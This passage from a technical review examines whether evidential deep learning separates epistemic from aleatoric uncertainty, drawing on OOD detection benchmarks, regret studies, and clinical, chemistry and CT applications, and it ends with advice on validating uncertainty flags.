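Since pasted objects only approximate the unknown objects on real roads, Hölle and colleagues make this classifier evidential. With 98 units of evidence for "unfamiliar" and none for "familiar", the Dirichlet parameters are 99 and 1, so the estimated ratio is 99. With only half a unit of evidence for "unfamiliar", they are 1.5 and 1, and the ratio of 1.5 does not strongly favor either label. On five driving datasets, this version consistently outperformed the same estimator without evidence, with an average false positive rate of 2.5 percent. The fit term in their loss is again the cross-entropy of the mean, so the penalty still influences the amount of evidence. The evidence concerns whether a pixel is familiar, not which class it belongs to, so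 these results do not validate the epistemic term of the original classifier.

Detection scores can overstate performance if the OOD examples used in training resemble those in the test. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained the final stage of a detector partly on 5,000 pictures of house numbers, then tested it on the other 21,032 pictures from the same set and on two other kinds of unfamiliar input. The detector's average AUROC was 0.948, compared with 0.883 for an ensemble that had not trained on house numbers. Some of this advantage probably comes from training on pictures similar to those in the test.

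### The depth network outdoors

In 2020, Amini and colleagues took an evidential depth network trained on indoor scenes and tested it on outdoor driving scenes from ApolloScape. Neither this network nor the dropout and ensemble baselines had trained on out-of-distribution examples. The researchers averaged the predicted entropy over each test image's pixels. These averages were clearly higher for the driving scenes than for unseen indoor ones, and they describe the evidential network as on par with the baselines.

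The experiments also included adversarial inputs, which are familiar images with small changes calculated to cause large errors. As the changes grew larger, the errors of all methods grew. The evidential network's entropy also rose steadily, and its regions of high uncertainty still matched the locations of the errors.

These results support using the network as an alarm, but they provide little evidence about its epistemic term. The entropy of the predictive t-distribution is the same everywhere on the path of equal likelihood, whatever the ratio E/A. A score based on E would not have been much more informative, since Meinert and colleagues found that √E and the forecast's total width gave nearly the same results on this task. Outdoor scenes also differ from indoor rooms in many obvious ways, so the test does not show how the network would react to a slightly unusual room.

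### Evidential classifiers on ImageNet

The *probly* benchmark (Hofman et al., 2026) contains harder cases. It compares 23 methods and an ordinary classifier, all using the same network architecture and with ImageNet as the familiar data. Its near-OOD sets contain objects that are easy to confuse with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. One set's creators checked each of its 5,879 images to make sure none showed an ImageNet class. The far-OOD sets are the textures and the plant and animal pictures mentioned earlier.

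The table shows the average AUROC over three runs for some of the methods.

| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Evidential classifier | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 |

Posterior Network came last on both tests and was only slightly better than random guessing. The evidential classifier of Sensoy and colleagues did better than five or six other methods but worse than the ordinary classifier. Both methods used vacuity as the score, so the benchmark also tests how well their variance ratio detects unfamiliar inputs.

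The ordinary classifier has no second-order distribution and therefore no epistemic term. Temperature scaling only divides its raw outputs by a constant, which makes its probabilities more or less extreme. The ordinary classifier beats the evidential classifier both with and without temperature scaling, so a fairly good AUROC does not require a model of epistemic uncertainty.

The two best methods are credal, meaning that they represent uncertainty by a set of plausible distributions instead of a distribution over them. The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, so its advantage over the ensemble comes entirely from a different calculation on the same outputs. It finds the lowest and highest probability the networks give each class, forms the set of all distributions within these limits, and uses the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in that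 set as E.

Hofman and colleagues see the poor results as further evidence that evidential methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The results also weaken Jürgens and colleagues' view that such methods can still be good at detection, but performance depends on the dataset and settings. On CIFAR-10, the evidential classifier reached an AUROC of 0.861 on near-OOD and 0.890 on far-OOD images, close to the ordinary classifier's 0.872 and 0.912. Natural Posterior Network, tested only on CIFAR-10, scored 0.256 and 0.220. It usually gave unfamiliar pictures more evidence than familiar ones, even though its evidence has been proved to vanish for inputs scaled up without bound.

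### Detection, labelling and regret

Regret depends on the labels, how noisy they are and the loss function, but a density ratio depends on none of these. In the earlier example of a line through the origin, the ratio E/A is zero at x = 0 because all such lines agree there. If the true relationship is such a line, the prediction at 0 cannot be wrong, so the regret is zero too. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should still flag x = 0, because there are no training inputs nearby. More data of the same kind would reduce E everywhere else but leave the density ratio unchanged.

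Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a simulated curve for which they can calculate every optimal score. The curve oscillates rapidly with little noise in one region, has few training points in another, and has a lot of noise in a third. They use each score to select a fifth of the inputs. The optimal detector selects the sparse region, the score that minimizes total error rejects the noisy region, and the score that minimizes regret selects the places where the prediction is wrong. Choosing which inputs to label is a different problem again, because the most useful label is the one that most improves predictions across all inputs.

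They then tested whether real methods show the same disagreement by applying fourteen of them to CIFAR-10, again calculating regret from the repeated human labels. In the regret test, a model abstains on the inputs with the highest epistemic scores, and a method does well if those inputs also have the highest regret. They normalised the measure so that methods with better predictions have no automatic advantage. In the labelling test, each method starts with 1,000 labelled images, then picks 1,000 more and retrains in each of nine rounds.

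| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Rank in near-OOD detection | Rank in choosing labels | Rank in finding regret (log loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Evidential classifier | 0.861 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Posterior Network | 0.837 | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| SWAG | 0.822 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.256 | 14 | 11 | 14 |

SWAG, which samples weights based on snapshots from continued training, ranks near the bottom for detection but second for regret. Across the fourteen methods, the rank correlation between detection and regret was 0.18 for near-OOD inputs and 0.04 for far-OOD inputs. The correlation between choosing labels and regret was also 0.18. Random variation between training runs is not the main cause of these low correlations, because the regret rankings from two runs had a correlation of 0.93. With only fourteen methods,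 however, a correlation must exceed about 0.54 to differ significantly from zero, so the low correlations do not rule out a moderate relationship.

The correlation between detection and regret varied across the other datasets. The median was 0.21 on image datasets from fields such as microscopy and plankton research. On a dataset of faces with several guesses of each person's age, it was 0.64 for near-OOD inputs and 0.47 for far-OOD inputs.

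The evidential classifier comes first for regret with the normalisation but last without it, because it ranks its own errors well but these errors are unusually large. A likely reason is that the penalty, which had a weight of 1 in these networks, keeps the evidence low. If a picture clearly belongs to one of ten classes and all the evidence supports that class, a vacuity of u gives the class a predicted probability of 1 − 0.9u, so the regret under log loss is −ln(1 − 0.9u). Vacuity then ranks the regret perfectly, because the lack of evidence is what makes the probability too low.

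Training settings also affect the labelling test. The evidential classifier's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.81 in this comparison but only 0.62 in the *probly* benchmark, which used a very similar procedure. Even a perfect estimate of regret would not guarantee good labels. When Paplhám and colleagues chose labels by the true regret, results on most of the specialised image datasets were close to or below those of random selection.

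The face dataset shows that a poor detection score need not mean that the network lacks the relevant information. The near-OOD inputs were drawings, dolls and animals, which have no human age to estimate. The fourteen methods detected them with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.68, while a simple classifier trained on the same image features to separate them from the familiar faces reached 0.98. But the classifier still reached 0.94 when Paplhám and colleagues replaced these inputs with ordinary human faces from the same source. Much of what it detected was therefore the style of the source, which has little to do with whether the network can estimate an age.

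### What AUROC says about the decomposition

A high AUROC means that a score separates the two datasets in the test, which is enough to flag later unfamiliar inputs if they resemble the ones tested. But AUROC depends only on how the score ranks inputs, so it can be high even when the values of E, A and their ratio are all arbitrary.

Given any trained evidential regression network and a separate OOD detector with a positive score d(x), we can replace the network's ν with 1/d(x) at every input and adjust β to keep the likelihood the same. The forecasts and their total variance do not change, but the ratio E/A now equals d(x) and has the detector's AUROC. The same construction works for a Dirichlet distribution if we keep the mean fixed and change α₀.

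A low AUROC counts against using vacuity or 1/ν as an alarm, but it doesn't show that E is wrong either, because E can be correct and still low on unfamiliar inputs, as for the line at x = 0. To judge E itself, we need to run the earlier check with added labels or, where repeated labels allow it, compare E with the regret.

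## Flagging unreliable predictions where errors are costly

A hospital or laboratory needs to know which predictions it can act on and what to do about the others. A single uncertainty score can rank predictions, but choosing a remedy requires knowing the type of uncertainty. When aleatoric uncertainty is high, the forecast needs a wide interval, which only a better measurement or an additional input feature can narrow. When epistemic uncertainty is high, more training data would help, as would review by a specialist who has seen similar cases. Specialist review is less useful when aleatoric uncertainty is high, because a specialist cannot recover detail that a blurred scan does not contain.

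Suppose a clinic uses a network to predict the concentration of a drug in patients' blood, in milligrams per litre. The clinic considers the aleatoric variance A high when it exceeds 4 and the epistemic variance E high when it exceeds 1.

| Patient | A | E | Total | E/A | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Use the prediction |
| 2 | 9 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 0.03 | Report a wide interval or take a blood sample |
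| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Refer to a specialist |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 | 0.375 | Refer and take a blood sample |

A cut-off of 1 on E/A flags only patient 3. It misses patient 4, whose E is twice patient 3's and whose total variance is more than five times as high, because patient 4's A is also large. Any cut-off low enough to flag patient 4 also flags patient 1, whose prediction is the most reliable of the four.

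A cut-off of 2 on the total variance correctly separates patient 1 from the rest, but it does not show which of the others need a specialist. Splitting the variance into A and E is useful here because it helps the clinic choose between remedies. If the clinic can only accept or reject a prediction, the weighted sum of A and E from Paplhám and colleagues is the better rule.

Choosing the right action depends on accurate estimates of both aleatoric variance (A) and epistemic variance (E). Patient 3 has a total variance of 4, and an evidential regression network could fit its training data equally well with an A of 3.8 and an E of 0.2. Both values are below the thresholds, so the clinic would use the prediction unchecked.

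### Filters and weights based on the epistemic term

In *Evidential Deep Learning for Guided Molecular Property Prediction and Discovery* (2021), Soleimany, Amini and colleagues applied evidential regression to chemistry, where a wrong prediction can waste a laboratory experiment. Their networks predicted molecular properties from the graph of atoms and bonds. They used E as the uncertainty score and compared it with the variance across predictions from five separately trained networks and the variance across five dropout samples. The table shows the RMSE, averaged over ten trials, for all test molecules and for the 5 percent with the lowest uncertainty.

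| Property | Ensemble, all | Ensemble, most certain 5% | Evidential, all | Evidential, most certain 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Solvation energy | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Atomisation energy | 112 | 69 | 115 | 10 |

Soleimany and colleagues write that the evidential network had the lowest error among the most certain 5 percent on three of the four datasets. Their figures support this for only two, although the difference for solvation energy is within the margin of error. On lipophilicity, filtering by E hardly reduced the error.

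Soleimany and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to 0.2 after comparing the coverage of the predicted intervals on the test molecules. They assumed a Gaussian forecast for these intervals, and E is the only uncertainty they define for the evidential network. If E was the variance of that Gaussian, good coverage requires E to match the whole squared error, including noise, which would make E an estimate of total uncertainty.

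In a second application, they trained a network on 2,335 molecules with known effects on the growth of *E. coli* and applied it to a drug-repurposing library. They selected the molecules with the strongest predicted effect, removed those with a high E and checked the rest against existing laboratory results. The proportion that inhibited growth was 78 percent without the filter and over 95 percent with a strict one. Filtering by the ensemble's variance also raised the proportion, but by less.

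This retrospective test used molecules that other researchers had chosen to measure. The filter only removes candidates with high predicted activity, so it cannot recover an effective antibiotic that the network wrongly predicts to be inactive. E tended to be higher where the library had little overlap with the training molecules. A strict filter therefore favours candidates similar to known ones, which is a disadvantage in a search for new kinds of antibiotic. Soleimany and colleagues did not compare E with A or with the sum of the two, so their results show that E can rank errors, but not whether separating it from A helps.

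Computed tomography (CT) offers a way to use E as a continuous weight. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through the body from many angles, and a low dose makes these measurements noisy. *ELECTRIC* combines them with an image proposed by an evidential network. For each pixel, the weight on the proposal is

λ_min + (λ_max − λ_min)/(1 + κE)

where λ_min and λ_max are the lowest and highest allowed weights and κ is a constant. With limits of 1 and 10, the weight is 10 if E is zero, 5.5 if κE is 1 and 2 if κE is 8. The reconstruction thus relies more on the X-ray measurements where E is high. A does not enter the weight, because the reconstruction already accounts for measurement noise separately.

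On 17 image slices from two patients who were not in the training data, the adaptive weight gave an RMSE of 0.0146, compared with 0.0156 for a fixed weight tuned on another patient. The adaptive weight was better on every slice, but two patients are too few for a clinical conclusion, and the author presents the work as a feasibility study. The median rank correlation between E and the actual error was only 0.32. The pattern of E also changed so much during training that the author averaged the outputs from eight late stages of the same run.

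The paper does not test a weight based on the network's A or on its total uncertainty. An earlier pilot without a trained network used a weight that depended on how much reconstructions varied under repeated simulated noise, which is mostly aleatoric. This adaptive weight was about as accurate as a tuned fixed weight. Setting the overall weight too high raised the error by 0.7 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for the fixed weight. The comparison favors the adaptive weight, because it was increased only about threefold and the fixed weight about tenfold. Still, the result suggests that some of the benefit of an adaptive weight does not require an epistemic term.

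### Errors in critical classes

Mutual information does not show which classes the plausible models disagree about. This matters if mistaking a severe disease for a healthy eye is much worse than the reverse. *Not Just How Much, But Where* introduces an epistemic term for each class,

C_k = Var[p_k]/(2m_k)

where m_k is again the mean probability of class k. The terms add up approximately to the mutual information. Dividing by the mean corrects for the fact that Var[p_k] cannot exceed m_k(1−m_k), which is only 0.056 for a class with a mean of 0.06. If the predicted probability has a standard deviation of 0.05, C_k is 0.021 at a mean of 0.06 but only 0.0025 at a mean of 0.5.

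The main test used 39,970 photographs of retinas, graded for diabetic damage. The two most severe of the four grades counted as critical. The researchers sampled 30 sets of weights from a Bayesian network and deferred the images with the highest scores to a human. They then measured the miss rate, which is the share of the remaining critical images that the network classified as safe. The table gives this rate averaged over all levels of coverage and at 80 percent coverage, where the network keeps 80 percent of the images.

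| Score for deferral | Average miss rate | Miss rate at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy (total uncertainty) | 0.604 | 0.401 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.339 |
| Variance, summed over critical classes | 0.650 | 0.409 |
| Highest C_k among critical classes | 0.285 | 0.302 |

The first two scores come from the same 30 predictions, so comparing them tests part of the split. The epistemic term alone led to fewer missed critical cases than total uncertainty. Even with the best score at 80 percent coverage, the network labelled 30 percent of the remaining critical images as safe.

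The advantage of C_k also depended on how the researchers approximated the distribution over weights. With dropout, its average miss rate was 0.419, about the same as for mutual information (0.425). A more complicated score, based on probability moving between safe and critical classes, did best with dropout at 0.197, although its miss rate in the original test was 0.416. A hospital would therefore have to choose the score using validation data for its own network.

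The same paper includes a clinical test on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records, with a network that predicts whether a patient will die. The test measured how well the scores distinguished newborns from the kind of patients in the training data, not whether they could identify wrong predictions of survival. The sum of the C_k had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.802 for mutual information, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Using only the term for death, the critical class, made detection worse, with an AUROC of 0.740.

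All these scores require sampled predictions, and an evidential classifier cannot simply replace them. For a Dirichlet distribution, Var[p_k] is m_k(1−m_k)/(α₀+1), so

C_k = (1−m_k)/(2(α₀+1))

At a fixed α₀, C_k is higher when class k is less probable. With an α₀ of 20, C_k is 0.023 for a patient whose mean probability of severe disease is 0.05, and 0.012 for a patient with a mean of 0.5. Referring patients in descending order of C_k would put the first patient ahead of the second. This happens because a Dirichlet distribution has one total count, α₀, for all classes, so it cannot represent a lack of knowledge about one particular class.

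### Comparisons of total uncertainty

In other tests, researchers evaluated only total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues used it to reject ImageNet pictures and measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. Sensoy and colleagues' classifier and Posterior Network both did consistently worse than an ordinary classifier, as they had in detecting unfamiliar pictures.

Evidential training is also used for language models. Its usual penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes, so evidence for the correct class can grow without limit and make a model overconfident. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) describes a variant called IB-EDL, which counters this by limiting how much information about the input the network keeps in its internal representation.

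*Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (Akturk, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) compared IB-EDL with other ways to fine-tune the language model Qwen2-7B, including ordinary fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling. The comparison used six sets of multiple-choice questions, and the values in the table are averages over the six. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

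| Method | NLL | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.16 | 8.7% |
| IB-EDL | 0.36 | 5.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.34 | 3.2% |

IB-EDL greatly improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but temperature scaling did better on five of the six sets by either measure. Accuracy was nearly the same for all three methods. Both measures depend only on the predicted probabilities, so this comparison does not show whether the evidence in a fine-tuned language model distinguishes the model's lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the question.

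### Validating the split

An operator who wants to choose actions based on the aleatoric term A and the epistemic term E should test both on the system as deployed, including any pretrained parts. The first check is to train the same network on 25, 50 and 100 percent of the data, with all other settings fixed, and compute both terms on the same held-out inputs. Where the training data are dense, E should roughly halve each time the data double, while A should level off. Comparing regions or classes separately is better, because an average can hide a region where E rises.

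We can check A by adding noise to the training labels. *Not Just How Much, But Where* replaced 10 to 50 percent of the labels with random ones and compared the relative changes in average A and average E, measured by mutual information, on clean test images. In its best Bayesian networks, which were trained from scratch, the relative change in E was at most 4 percent of the relative change in A. When only a Bayesian final part was trained on top of a frozen pretrained network, it was between 74 and 183 percent. Many practical systems build on pretrained networks, so this result is a reason to test the final system instead of a simplified version.

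But E should sometimes rise when noise increases. Suppose we start from a flat Dirichlet distribution for ten classes and observe 1,000 labels for the same kind of input. If all the labels agree, A is 0.07 nats and E is 0.0038. If half of them are random, A rises to 1.68 and E only to 0.0044. With variances, the ratio E/A stays at 1/α₀, so E must rise by the same factor as A even with exact updating. Similarly, doubling the variance of the noisy thermometer raises A from 4 to 8 and E from 0.01 to 0.02. For variances, we should check whether E rises by a much smaller amount than A in well-sampled regions.

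Both checks need to be repeated with different random seeds and values of λ. Two runs that each flag 100 of 1,000 inputs at random will share about 10 flags. If two runs with different seeds share only 30, most flags depend on the seed. Soleimany and colleagues found that small changes in λ had little effect on the error after filtering but did affect the calibration of their intervals. Flagging the 10 percent of inputs with the highest E is therefore safer than flagging every input with E above 1, but a rule that compares E with A needs both magnitudes to be right.

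The operator should then compare the split with the same network's total uncertainty score and with an ordinary temperature-scaled classifier. Each score should flag the same number of cases, so that the review work is equal. If total uncertainty catches as many errors as the split and the operator has only one possible action, there is no reason to use the split. If there are several actions, the test should also record whether each action worked, for example whether specialists corrected more errors among cases with a high E than among those with a high A.

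Thresholds should be set on labelled data that represent the deployment setting and were not used for training or for choosing λ. All of a patient's images should be on the same side of the split between training and test data. The precision of the estimated detection rate depends more on the number of errors in the sample than on the number of cases. If 300 cases contain six errors and the flag catches five, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from 36 to 99.6 percent. Errors should also be counted by class. Davies and colleagues found that α₀ could differ strongly between classes in text classification, in which case a single threshold on it would flag some classes far more often than others.

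### Flags that only trigger a review

Some researchers accept that evidential uncertainty is not a true posterior and use it anyway. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) model the probability that a user clicks on a search result as the probability that the user looks at its position times the probability that the result is attractive. They learn a beta distribution for each of these probabilities. They show that their training objective can always concentrate these distributions on single points, consistent with criticism by Bengs and Jürgens and their colleagues. They still defend the approach as a practical heuristic, citing Meinert and colleagues, who made the same case for regression.

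The argument is reasonable if a flag only sends a prediction to a human reviewer, since flagging then only requires ranking predictions well by how likely they are to be wrong. A false alarm takes some of the reviewer's time, but an unflagged error is worse because nobody will look at it.

Flagging unreliable predictions can reduce errors or add them, depending on how many predictions people checked before. Suppose a network makes 10,000 predictions, of which 300 are wrong. The system flags 1,000 predictions, and reviewers correct the 200 errors among them. If nobody checked the predictions before, the number of errors falls from 300 to 100. But if staff used to check all 10,000, the system saves nine-tenths of their work and lets through 100 errors that they could have caught.

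Lowering the threshold catches the missed errors only if their scores are just below it. It helps little when all members of an ensemble make the same mistake, or when a network assigns too much evidence to unfamiliar inputs, as Natural Posterior Network did. A threshold low enough to flag such confident errors would also flag many correct predictions.

Operators can estimate how many errors remain by reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases. In the example, 100 of the 9,000 unflagged predictions are wrong, so a sample of 500 should contain five or six errors. If reviewers find none, they can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate among unflagged cases is below 0.6 percent. This audit works whether or not A and E are correct, and repeating it can show whether the flag has become less reliable as the inputs change. For the retinal network, an audit of the critical cases would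 have shown a miss rate of 30 percent, far too high for the flag to replace a full review.
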